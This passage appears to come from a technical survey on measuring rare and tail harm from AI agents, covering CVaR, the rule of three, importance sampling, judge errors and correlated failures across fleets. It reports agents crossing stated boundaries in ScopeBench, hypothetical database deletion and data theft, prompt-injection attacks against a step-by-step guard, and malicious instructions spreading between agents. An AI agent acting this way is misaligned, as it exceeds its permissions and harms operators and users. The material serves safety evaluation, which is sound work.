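SHARP's tail consists of the prompts with the worst results. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 language models and collected one answer to each prompt from each model. The models used no tools and took no actions, so the study concerns models rather than agents. Three language models, in some cases including ones being tested, judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims.

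Each of the four scores lies between 0 and 1. The group combines them as if they were probabilities of independent failures, so that the combined harm score is

$$H = 1 - (1-h_1)(1-h_2)(1-h_3)(1-h_4).$$

Four scores of 0.5 give 0.94. Scores for bad answers are close together just below 1, so the group spreads them out by using the *log-risk* $L = -\log(1-H)$. A harm score of 0.9 becomes 2.3, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The main result for each model is the CVaR of the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 prompts. Six of the 11 models are shown here.

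| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR of the worst 5%, log-risk | CVaR of the worst 5%, harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 0.965 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 0.967 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 0.998 |

Abhishek and colleagues' published averages don't support their claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Ranking all 11 models by mean and by CVaR gives the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change places. Those two have nearly the same mean, and their CVaRs differ by only 8%. The group's example of a threefold difference in the tail compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral-Large, whose mean log-risk is about eight times as high. Across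 the 11 models, means differ by a factor of almost 14 and CVaRs by a factor of 5.

For these models and prompts, then, the average would have been almost as good a guide as CVaR. But the prompts were all chosen to be sensitive, and a model that handles such prompts badly on average will usually have bad worst cases too. In ordinary use, where most questions are harmless, the average and CVaR could differ more, so CVaR may still be useful for language models.

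The group describes its scores as meaningful only for ranking answers, but CVaR is an average, so it also depends on the distances between scores. Switching to a log scale changes those distances and can change which model has the lower CVaR. For the same answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower CVaR than Qwen3 on the log scale and a higher one on the original scale. To conclude that either model has the safer tail, someone has to decide how much worse a harm score of 0.99 is than one of 0.9.

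Each model answered each prompt only once, so a prompt may be in a model's worst 5% because the model always answers it badly or because it happened to do so that time. The group acknowledges that a low score may also mean that the model refused to answer. Two of the tested models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also judges. The group reports that the ranking of the models was stable when it removed individual judges, but it did not compare the judges' verdicts with those of people.

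### Limiting the tail while an agent works

The three studies above measure a tail after the fact. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, use one to decide whether an agent may take its next step. Their measure belongs to a wider family, the *spectral risk measures*, which give each outcome a weight that depends on its place in the order from least to most harmful:

$$M = \int_0^1 \sigma(u)\,F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

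Here $F^{-1}(u)$ is the severity that a share $u$ of outcomes do not exceed. The weights $\sigma(u)$ are never negative, never fall as outcomes get worse, and add up to 1. Weighting all outcomes equally gives the mean, and weighting only the worst share, equally within it, gives CVaR. An operator who cares about both can mix them. For example, half the mean plus half the CVaR of the worst 10% is 55 for B and 10 for C.

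The guard that Pan and colleagues built starts each job with a risk budget of 20. Before each step, the guard samples 200 versions of what the agent might produce. It scores the risk of each, partly by fixed rules and partly with another language model, and calculates a weighted average of the 11 riskiest. If the result exceeds the remaining budget, the guard rejects the step and asks for another action. After three failed retries, it ends the job. Each completed step uses up some of the budget, so a risky early step leaves less for later steps.

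The fixed rules give an irreversible action a cost of at least 13.2 if its risk is rated "high" and at least 26.4 if it is rated "critical". Before the language model's score adjusts these costs, the budget therefore covers only one high-risk irreversible action and no critical ones.

The tail here contains the worst of the possible outputs at one step, not the worst episodes or tasks. It can show that a step sometimes goes wrong, but 200 samples will usually miss a very rare mistake. An output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 2% chance of appearing among them.

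The group tested the guard against attackers who plant malicious instructions, and mainly reports how often the attacks succeeded. Averaged over four models, from Llama 3 70B to GPT-5.2, the guard reduced the success rate from 77% to 45% when the instructions were in the user's request, and from 49% to 30% when they were in material the agent read. These reductions are useful, but they average a yes-or-no result. The CVaR of the worst 5% is 1, the maximum, with or without the guard, because far more than 5% of attacks still succeeded.

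The researchers also replaced the tail measure with a plain average, and attacks succeeded much more often. With GPT-5.2 and instructions in the user's request, the success rate rose from 48% to 78%. They take this as evidence that the tail matters. But the average of 200 risk scores can't be higher than the average of the 11 highest, so the guard let more steps through with the same budget of 20. A plain average with a smaller budget might have worked as well, as a stricter mean budget did for some of the simulated robots.

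A related test removed the guard's weights, and with GPT-4o the success rate rose from 40% to 68%. This result is harder to explain. The weights rise by only about 5% from the least to the most risky of the 11 outputs, so the guard's measure is practically the CVaR of the worst 5%, and removing them should change almost nothing. The version without weights probably differed in some other way too.

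The direct evidence about the tail is a set of curves showing how often steps reached each risk level. High-risk steps were much rarer with the guard than with four other defenses. But the group measured these risks with the same scorer that the guard uses to reject steps, so a harmful action that the scorer underrates would pass the guard and also look harmless in the curves. In a fairer test, people or a separate judge would grade the damage from each successful attack, and the group would then compare the CVaR over whole episodes with and without the guard.

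## How many episodes it takes to measure rare harm

Agent A did no severe harm in 100 test episodes, while agent B destroyed a database in one of its 100. This is only weak evidence that A is less likely to destroy a database. Even if A did so in 2% of episodes, twice B's rate in the test, it would have a 13% chance of completing 100 episodes without destroying one.

Suppose an agent commits a violation with probability $p$ in each episode, independently of the others. Its chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance is down to 5%:

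$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. An agent with a violation rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a violation. The probability that the rate is below the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on how safe the agent seemed before the test.

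| Clean episodes | 95% upper limit on the violation rate | Violations this allows in a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 550 | 0.54% | 5,400 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

BARC-Bench ran each of its four models for 550 episodes, and all four committed violations. Even zero violations in 550 episodes would have been compatible with a rate of more than 5,000 per million episodes.

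The rule works for any yes-or-no event, so testers can apply it to a single class of severity. Under the limits suggested earlier, they would need 14 episodes without harm to show that an agent meets the 20% limit on harm below severity 10, 299 for the 1% limit on harm from 10 to 999, and about 3 million for the one-in-a-million limit on anything worse.

A single violation in n episodes raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so testers would need 4.7 million episodes to bring that limit down to one in a million. B's single accident in 100 episodes is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 4,000 to one in 18.

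An operator can't tell from a clean record how severe the first accident will be. But if no episode can do more harm than some maximum $L$, then $n$ clean episodes imply that the mean harm per episode is at most about $3L/n$. The operator can lower this bound by a factor of ten by running ten times as many clean episodes, but it is usually much easier to cut the maximum harm to a tenth, for example with a lower spending limit on the agent's bank card.

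### Several runs of one task

BARC-Bench's 550 episodes were five runs of each of 110 tasks, and repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about an agent's work in general. If the agent behaves like D, which either always or never breaks a rule on a given task, the four runs after the first add no information. A perfect record would then count as only 110 episodes, and the upper limit would be 2.7% instead of 0.54%.

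The tasks were not fully independent either, because language models wrote 47 of them based on the other 63. Li and colleagues at Scale AI warn that two requests may test the same decision in different situations. If the 47 added no new information, the limit would be 4.6%.

Most agents probably fall between these extremes. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. In the variance formula that Milletarì and Kundu use, this is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+q)$. Rearranging their formula shows that $N$ runs of each of $M$ tasks give as precise an average as

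$$\frac{NM}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent episodes. All $NM$ runs count fully if $\rho$ is zero, and only $M$ of them count if $\rho$ is 1. In their simulated example with 20 tasks, $\rho$ is one third. The 400 runs are then worth about 55 independent ones, and unlimited runs of the same tasks would be worth only 60.

Running 550 tasks once each therefore gives a better estimate of the mean violation rate than running 110 tasks five times each. However, writing a realistic task usually takes much more work than running it again, and testers who run each task only once can't calculate safety pass^5.

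### How much data each measure needs

The table shows how uncertain B's results are after 100 episodes. The standard errors treat the episodes as independent, except for safety pass^5, where they treat the 20 tasks as independent.

| Measure | B's result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean violation rate | 1% | 1 percentage point |
| Mean severity | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | 100 | 100 |
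| Safety pass^5 | 95% | 5 percentage points |

In each case, the standard error is about as large as the harm or failure rate, because all four results depend on a single accident. With $j$ accidents, the relative error is roughly $1/\sqrt{j}$, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 accidents. For B that means about 10,000 episodes, and switching among the four measures doesn't reduce that number, because the harm comes from one kind of rare accident.

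CVaR needs more data than the mean when an agent often does harm of varying severity. The mean then uses every episode, while the CVaR of the worst 10% rests on a tenth of them. For a share $a$ of $n$ episodes, the variance of the CVaR estimate is approximately

$$\frac{V + (1-a)(\text{CVaR}_a-\text{VaR}_a)^2}{an},$$

where $V$ is the variance of severity within the worst share. The first term comes from the scatter among the worst episodes, and the second from uncertainty about where the worst share begins.

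Suppose severities follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. After 100 episodes, the relative error is 10% for the mean, 13% for the CVaR of the worst 10%, and about 25% for the CVaR of the worst 1%. Matching the precision of the mean would take nearly twice as many episodes for the worst 10% and about six times as many for the worst 1%. The difference is greater for a heavy-tailed distribution, because severities within the worst share vary much more.

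A more basic problem with the usual standard error of pass^k is that it is zero when every run passes, as if the result were certain. If testers run a task exactly $k$ times, the estimate for that task is 1 when every run passes and 0 otherwise. Its variance is $p^k(1-p^k)$, where $p$ is the true chance of a pass. Testers don't know $p$, so they use the observed pass rate, and when that rate is 1 the formula gives zero. Milletarì and Kundu point out that passing every run does not establish that the true probability is 1.

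Seeing $k$ clean runs is very weak evidence that the next $k$ will be clean. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the 95% lower limit on $p^k$ is 5% for any $k$. An agent that was safe in all five runs of a payroll task might still have only a 5% chance of being safe in all of the next five. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is at least 95%, testers would need about 290 clean runs of that one task.

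An average over many tasks is more reliable because testers can count tasks instead of runs. If an agent were safe in all five runs on each of 110 independently chosen tasks, the lower limit on its safety pass^5 would be 97.3%. This limit applies to the average for similar tasks and doesn't guarantee a high score on any particular one.

### Why testing alone cannot establish extreme reliability

Engineers met the same problem long before AI agents. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long it would take to test software for uses such as flight control. If the software is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a copy that just meets this limit will run for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years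 with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Developers who fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement may still need an impractical amount of time to reach the target. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this extrapolation on data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

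A backup is another possible shortcut, but as in the aviation example, it helps only if the two parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't verify this independence for separately written programs when failure rates are so low. The same objection applies to using a second language model to check the first one's actions, since the same file may mislead both.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that developers of the most critical software did not usually demonstrate its reliability rigorously. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the official standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest safety level, but recognizes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

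Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If software receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the full test in their example would take only 1.3 years. Agents can fit this exception better than flight software does because a developer can run many copies at once. If an episode takes ten minutes, 3 million episodes would take 57 years one after another but only three weeks on 1,000 copies. A large developer could therefore test for a rate of one in a million. Testing for one in a billion would take the same 1,000 copies 57 years, and the model would be obsolete long before the test ended.

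### What forty failures can show

Testers can establish much lower probabilities if the harm requires several steps. Suppose an agent could steal a company's data only by finding a credential, logging in, gaining administrator rights and copying the files. Testers can set up the situation at the start of each step, or *milestone*, and see whether the agent passes it, even if the agent hasn't completed the earlier steps itself.

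In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what such tests show if the agent never passes a milestone. They use published results in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones. Given each model's 40 failures, they ask how many attempts (single tries at one milestone) it could make in deployment with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task stays at or below 1%.

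The answer is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed. Both figures use an upper limit of 8.8% on $p$, the probability that the agent passes each milestone in a single attempt. At that limit, the chance of 40 failures in 40 attempts, $(1-p)^{40}$, is 2.5%.

If failures erase all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row, and the probability of that is $0.088^4$, or about 0.006%. A series of $B$ attempts contains $B-3$ places where such a streak could start, so the agent's chance of completing the task is at most

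$$(B-3)\,p^4.$$

By this formula, the risk stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. The formula slightly overstates the risk, and a computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere in the series. The chance of that is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11.

The difference grows with the length of the deployment. To bound the chance of completion at 0.01% over a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 failed test attempts with a full reset and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. Progress includes notes from earlier attempts and any access token that the agent has found and saved. Operators who wipe the agent's workspace after every failure can therefore draw a much stronger conclusion from a test with no completions.

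These results depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the *transport assumption*, which the tests do not check. Under this assumption, an agent in deployment is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier. But an agent that reaches the third milestone by itself may have learned something on the way that the prepared state leaves out. They cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete a whole task. The method also assumes there is no other route to the goal.

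The calculation can be badly wrong if success at the milestones has a shared cause. Suppose 8.8% of companies keep an administrator password in a shared folder, and the agent passes every milestone at those companies and none elsewhere. If each test run used a fresh, randomly chosen company, 40 failures would be just as likely as before. But the agent would complete all four milestones at 8.8% of companies, not the 0.006% found by multiplying four probabilities. Multiplying them is wrong when one circumstance determines all four results. Forty failed runs of the whole task would have given a higher limit, 8.8% per run, but without assuming that the milestones are independent.

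### Making rare failures common

In *importance sampling*, testers run an altered, less safe version of the model. To correct for the change, they give each answer a weight, the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the altered one would. If $h_i$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ answers is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\,\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}.$$

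Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered one does so once in five. If every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely from the altered model, each gets a weight of 1/2,000. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model would contain about 100 harmful ones. Their weights would add up to about 0.05, and dividing that by 500 gives an estimate of about one in 10,000 for the original model. If testers sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

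Angell and colleagues made their altered models by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal state as it writes. They found these numbers by comparing that state on safe and unsafe examples. To keep the altered model close to the original, they could mix the two models' probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. The closer the two models are, the less the weights vary and the more reliable the estimate is.

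The group's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest failures. For example, the group estimated that Phi-4 would give harmful help with demeaning someone because of their gender about once in 200 billion answers, which is too rare to check by ordinary sampling.

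Testers need access to the model's weights to use this method, so most outside testers can't use it on commercial models. The method also depends on a judge to recognize harmful answers. If the altered model almost never produces one kind of harm, a sample will probably miss it, and the estimate will usually be too low.

Angell and colleagues tested their method only on single answers to fixed sets of prompts, from models that don't reason before answering. They describe how to extend it to conversations by multiplying the ratios for every turn, but this could make the estimates much less stable, because a few episodes with large weights could determine the result. For example, an episode with a ratio of 0.8 at each of 50 steps has a final weight of about 0.00001, while an episode with a ratio of 1 at each step has a weight of 1.

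A related approach is to search for the situations in which an agent is most likely to fail. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) did this for simulated driving and a simulated humanoid robot. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough training data, so the researchers trained a program to predict failures using records from weaker, related agents. They then focused testing on the situations where the program predicted a high risk of failure. They found failures in minutes to hours instead of days, and could still estimate the agent's overall failure rate by correcting for how they had selected the situations.

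This works only if the weaker agents fail in ways similar to the stronger one. An early version of a coding agent may never get far enough to find a stray access token, so its failures would not help predict what a more capable version might do with one. Unless the results are corrected for how the search selected episodes, they can show only that a failure is possible, which is enough to fix the fault but not to estimate its rate.

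### Errors in scoring

The calculations so far assume that testers recognize every violation and never report a false one. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of safe episodes. A perfectly safe agent would then have a mean violation rate of 2% and a safety pass^5 of 0.98⁵, or 90%, the same as agent D. With 20 runs per task, its safety pass^20 would be 67%. Both scores assume that the false alarms are independent. If the judge misread the same 2% of tasks every time, the score would be 98% for any number of runs.

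A clean record is also weaker evidence if the judge misses violations. If a judge catches only half of all violations, the upper limit on the violation rate after $n$ clean episodes is about $6/n$ instead of $3/n$.

The BARC-Bench judge agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of 300 runs. Any two reviewers agreed on 93.3% of the runs on average, so all three must have agreed on about 270. The judge agreed with a unanimous panel 88.3% of the time. If both of the judge's figures are shares of all 300 runs, it was right on about 265 of the 270 unanimous runs but sided with the majority on only about 5 of the other 30. Its error rate on the unanimous runs would then be about 2%. Li and colleagues do not report how many errors were false alarms, so nobody can correct the safety scores for the judge's errors. The reviewers also saw the judge's verdicts, which may have increased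 the agreement.

Automatic checks can avoid most false alarms but miss many violations. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 security-testing tasks that they could complete only by crossing a stated boundary. In one, the agent had to look for a secret code in a help-desk system without changing who owned any ticket, but it could read the code only by reassigning a ticket to itself. A program could therefore flag a violation whenever an agent submitted the code.

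The program found 227 violations in 1,440 episodes. A language model then read the records of the other 1,213 and reported 331 more. In 46 of these, the agent had obtained the code by a forbidden route but never submitted it, sometimes because it realized it had gone too far. In the other 285, it had apparently crossed the boundary without finding the code.

A human expert reviewed 100 episodes without seeing the judge's verdicts. Of the 50 violations the judge had reported, 36 were real, and none of the 50 episodes it had cleared contained a violation. If the same share of all 331 reports was correct, there were about 465 violations in total, and the automatic program had found roughly half of them. The judge may still have missed some violations. By the rule of three, finding none in a sample of 50 is consistent with a rate of up to 6%, or about 50 of the 882 cleared episodes.

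Caldwell and colleagues estimate that the judge reported a violation in 9.5% of safe episodes. At that rate, a perfectly safe agent would have a safety pass^5 of about 61%, if the errors were independent. Many of these errors may reflect real disagreement about the rules. In a separate set of 100 episodes with five human reviewers each, at least one reviewer had also seen a violation in eight of the judge's nine false alarms.

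Testers can correct an average for such errors if they know how often the judge makes them. With $q$ for the share of episodes reported, $f$ for the false-alarm rate and $d$ for the share of real violations detected, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{q-f}{d-f}.$$

Caldwell and colleagues apply this correction to the episodes that the automatic program did not flag. For Claude Opus 4.8, it raises the share of episodes that stayed within bounds from 70% to 77%. For Trinity-Large-Thinking, the judge reported violations in 9.3% of episodes, slightly less than the 9.5% expected from false alarms alone. All of those reports could therefore be wrong, although the program separately verified eight violations by the model.

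False alarms are a serious problem when measuring rare harm. If an agent commits a violation in one of every 1,000 episodes and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the episodes without one, about 20 of every 21 reports are false. In a test of 3 million episodes, people would have to review about 60,000 false reports. Running the judge would cost about $690,000 at ScopeBench's average price of 23 cents per episode.

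Severe harm is often easier to score than a minor violation. A program can check whether a production database still exists, while a judge has to decide whether an agent went beyond its instructions. Testers can therefore use automatic checks for the most severe outcomes in a very large test, and have judges and human reviewers look for less obvious violations in a smaller sample.

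## From one episode to millions

Even a perfect judge grades one episode at a time, while a developer needs to know how much harm an agent will do in a year. That depends on the agent's *exposure*, the number of episodes it runs over a stated period. With $S_i$ for the severity of episode $i$ and $N$ for the exposure, the total harm is

$$T = S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_N.$$

One argument for tail measures, such as CVaR (the average severity of the worst share of episodes), starts from this sum:

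1. The harm an agent does in deployment is the sum of the harm in its episodes.
2. A few severe episodes make up most of that sum.
3. The violation rate counts a severe episode the same as a trivial one.
4. Testers should therefore report a tail measure.

The first three steps are a good case against the violation rate. If most of the harm comes from a few deleted databases, a count of broken rules is a poor forecast of it. But step 4 doesn't follow, because mean severity also counts a deleted database at its full weight. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

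$$E[T] = N\,E[S].$$

This equation holds however rare the severe episodes are, and even if many episodes go wrong together. If agent B's true rate of destroying a database is 1% of episodes, its mean severity is 10 and we should expect 10 million units of harm in a million episodes, all of it from destroyed databases. CVaR is a worse guide to this total, because B's CVaR of the worst 10% is ten times C's even though C would also do 10 million units of harm.

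Mean severity does fail if the test missed the severe episodes. CVaR then fails too, because testers calculate it from the same episodes.

### Expected accidents

If a severe accident has probability $p$ in each episode, the average number of accidents over $N$ episodes of deployment is $Np$. If the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one accident is $1-(1-p)^N$, or about $1-e^{-Np}$ when $p$ is small. The same formula applies in a test.

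Suppose $p$ is one in a million and the agent runs 10 million episodes. Its operator should expect 10 accidents and can be practically certain of at least one. Yet a test of 10,000 episodes has only a 1% chance of including one. If the agent does no other harm, 99% of such tests will give a severity of zero by every measure.

Chat models have even higher exposure. Schwarzer and Niekum imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A million test prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in ordinary use would include about a hundred.

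Because the total depends on $N$ as well as $p$, it can rise while agents get safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report written largely by people in the insurance industry, compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% in two years, but the number of incidents roughly quadrupled. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and the index combines very different kinds of incident, so these figures are only a rough illustration.

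Inputs also differ in risk. If input $i$ has its own probability $p_i$ of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful result is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i).$$

Jones and colleagues call this the *aggregate risk*, and tried to forecast it for up to 500,000 queries to language models. Their extreme-value forecasts, based on 1,000 test queries, were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, a factor of about 20. Fitting a bell curve to all the test scores gave an average error of 2.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 300. Even an error of a factor of 20 can be the difference between a 5% chance of harm and near certainty.

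### How far the total strays from its average

An agent that causes an average of 10 accidents a year will cause more in some years and fewer in others. If the episodes are independent and accidents are rare, the number of accidents follows a *Poisson distribution*, whose variance equals its mean. We can estimate the harm in a bad year by imagining many deployments of the same agent and averaging the harm in the worst 10% of them. The table shows this average for equally severe accidents with a probability of one in a million per episode.

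| Exposure | Average number of accidents | Chance of at least one | Worst 10% of deployments, as a multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10 |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 3.0 |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% | 1.6 |
| 100 million | 100 | over 99.9% | 1.2 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1.06 |

The multiple falls because good and bad luck increasingly cancel out. The standard deviation of the number of accidents is $\sqrt{Np}$, so its size relative to the mean is $1/\sqrt{Np}$. For a bell curve, the worst 10% of outcomes average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. When $Np$ is large, the multiple is therefore about

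$$1 + \frac{1.755}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

For a single episode, by contrast, the CVaR of the worst 10% is always ten times the mean here, since far fewer than 10% of episodes do any harm. Applying that multiple to a deployment of 10 million episodes would predict 100 accidents in a bad year, but the right figure is about 16. The difference between B and C also almost disappears over a million episodes. B would destroy about 10,000 databases, and the worst 10% of such deployments would do only about 2% more harm than the average one. C would do practically the same amount of harm.

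The table also shows why a developer and its customers can see the same agent differently. Suppose the 10 million episodes are divided equally among 1,000 customers. The developer can expect about 10 accidents and plan for them. Each customer has only a 1% chance of an accident, but a customer that has one suffers 100 times the average harm per customer.

Banks make a similar distinction between expected losses, which they budget for, and unexpected losses, which they hold capital against. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) explains that the unexpected loss is the gap between the average outcome and a very bad one. The paper is preliminary, and its two economists work in the Federal Reserve System but present the views as their own. Expected harm is nearly all of the total for a developer with many independent episodes, while most of the possible loss for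 a customer with one database is unexpected.

Per-episode CVaR is still relevant when each episode's harm falls on a different person. The robot tests by Tetteh and Fleming set a harm budget for each episode, which would make sense if every episode were a trip with a different passenger, since other passengers' safe trips don't make up for one passenger's injury. But a developer can't calculate the CVaR of its total harm by adding up the per-episode CVaRs.

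### When episodes go wrong together

Good and bad luck cancel out only if episodes are independent. Suppose one agent causes 1,000 failures a year on average, each independent of the others. A second agent has a 1% chance each year of causing 100,000 failures through a shared cause, and otherwise causes none. Both average 1,000 failures a year. But in the worst 1% of years, the first agent averages fewer than 1,100 failures, while the second causes 100,000.

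The mean is still correct for the second agent, but no single year can match it. The operator will usually see no failures, and occasionally a hundred times the mean. Running more episodes doesn't make the mean more representative if every added episode is vulnerable to the same cause.

Testing may not reveal such a risk either. A fault already in the model is comparatively easy to find, because it affects many test episodes. It is harder to anticipate a circumstance that arises later, such as a widely used tool starting to return wrong data. Suppose this has a 1% chance of happening in any month. A developer who runs a million test episodes in one week learns very little about that chance, because they all run under the same conditions. To show with 95% confidence that the monthly probability is at most 1%, the developer would need 299 months in which it never happened, or about 25 years.

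Nagaraj and Lee prove how a shared cause affects a large fleet of agents. In their model, agent $i$ does harm

$$H_i = J + e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is harm from the agent's own independent errors, with mean $\mu$, and $J$ is harm from a shared shock. The shock does harm $M$ to every episode with probability $r$ and otherwise does none. As the fleet grows, the independent errors average out to $\mu$, but every agent still has the same $J$. If $r$ is no larger than the share $a$, the average harm per agent has

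$$\text{mean} = Mr+\mu, \qquad \text{CVaR}_a \to \frac{Mr}{a}+\mu.$$

With $M = 100$, $r = 1\%$ and $\mu = 1$, the mean is 2 and the CVaR of the worst 10% is 11, however many agents there are. Without the shock, both would be 1 in a large fleet. Economists had already used this mathematics to model bank loans that default together in a recession. The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish how large $M$ or $r$ is for real agents, and Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative.

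Different agents' failures are probably not fully independent. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models for over 80% of deployments. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents using the same base model can fail at the same time on the same inputs, so adding more of them may not make a system more reliable.

Buying agents from several companies may protect against shared failures less than it seems to. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. A study described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) collected 48 programs that coding agents running on 23 models had written to the same specification, and found that many of the programs shared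 failures. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. These results don't establish the probability that thousands of deployed agents will do severe harm together, but they give reason to doubt that independent failure should be the default assumption.

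Agents can also affect one another. Nagaraj and Lee consider a fleet in which each agent adds a share $\lambda$ of the other agents' average harm to its own. The fleet's average harm is then $1/(1-\lambda)$ times what it would be without this influence, so $\lambda = 0.5$ doubles it. Suppose agents normally ignore each other and do harm of 1 on average, but under pressure they defer to each other with $\lambda = 0.9$, which raises the average to 10. If such pressure occurs 5% of the time, the mean is 1.45 and the CVaR of the worst 10% is 5.5, even in a huge fleet where every agent uses a different model. Nagaraj and Lee present this as common risk without a common model. The agents still share the conditions that put them all under pressure, so dividing them into groups that face separate conditions would reduce the risk.

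Harm can spread from agent to agent too, for example if one passes a malicious instruction to others. If each compromised agent compromises 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches about 10 before it dies out. Above an average of 1, a large outbreak becomes possible. In a large random network, the share $g$ of agents that it reaches solves

$$g = 1-e^{-cg},$$

where $c$ is the average number of others that each agent compromises. For $c = 1.5$, $g$ is 58%. Splitting the fleet into ten isolated groups limits an outbreak with a single starting point to 5.8%, but an attacker who can start one in every group can still reach 58%.

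A shared cause can even distort estimates of the expected harm from a single episode. Developers sometimes calculate this by multiplying the average probability of a harmful action, its average severity and the average number of systems within reach. An attack may raise all three at once, by prompting the harmful action, hiding it from the people who could reverse it and giving the agent wider access. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, the true expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the three averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of episodes but caused 98% of the worst 1%. Averaging the harm measured in complete episodes avoids the multiplication error, provided that attacks are as frequent in the test as they will be in deployment.

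### Heavy tails

So far, all severe accidents have done the same amount of harm. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few accidents are far worse than the rest. A standard example is the *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance that a harmful event exceeds severity $x$ is

$$P(S>x) = \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^b,$$

for any $x$ above a minimum $x_0$. The *index* $b$ determines how fast large events become rare. Events ten times as severe are about 16 times rarer when the index is 1.2, and 1,000 times rarer when it is 3.

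The severity that a share $t$ of events exceed is $x_0 t^{-1/b}$. Adding this up over the worst share $a$ of events, and dividing by the same sum over all events, gives the worst events' share of the harm:

$$\frac{\int_0^a x_0t^{-1/b}\,dt}{\int_0^1 x_0t^{-1/b}\,dt} = a^{\,1-1/b}.$$

The worst 1% of events account for 46% of the harm under an index of 1.2, but only 4.6% under an index of 3. They account for more than half only if the index is below about 1.18. Whether a few severe events cause most of the harm therefore depends on the index, which has to be measured.

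These percentages refer to harmful events, not to all episodes. B's accidents are rare, so a single one accounts for all of its harm. This is not evidence that the severity of B's accidents has a heavy tail.

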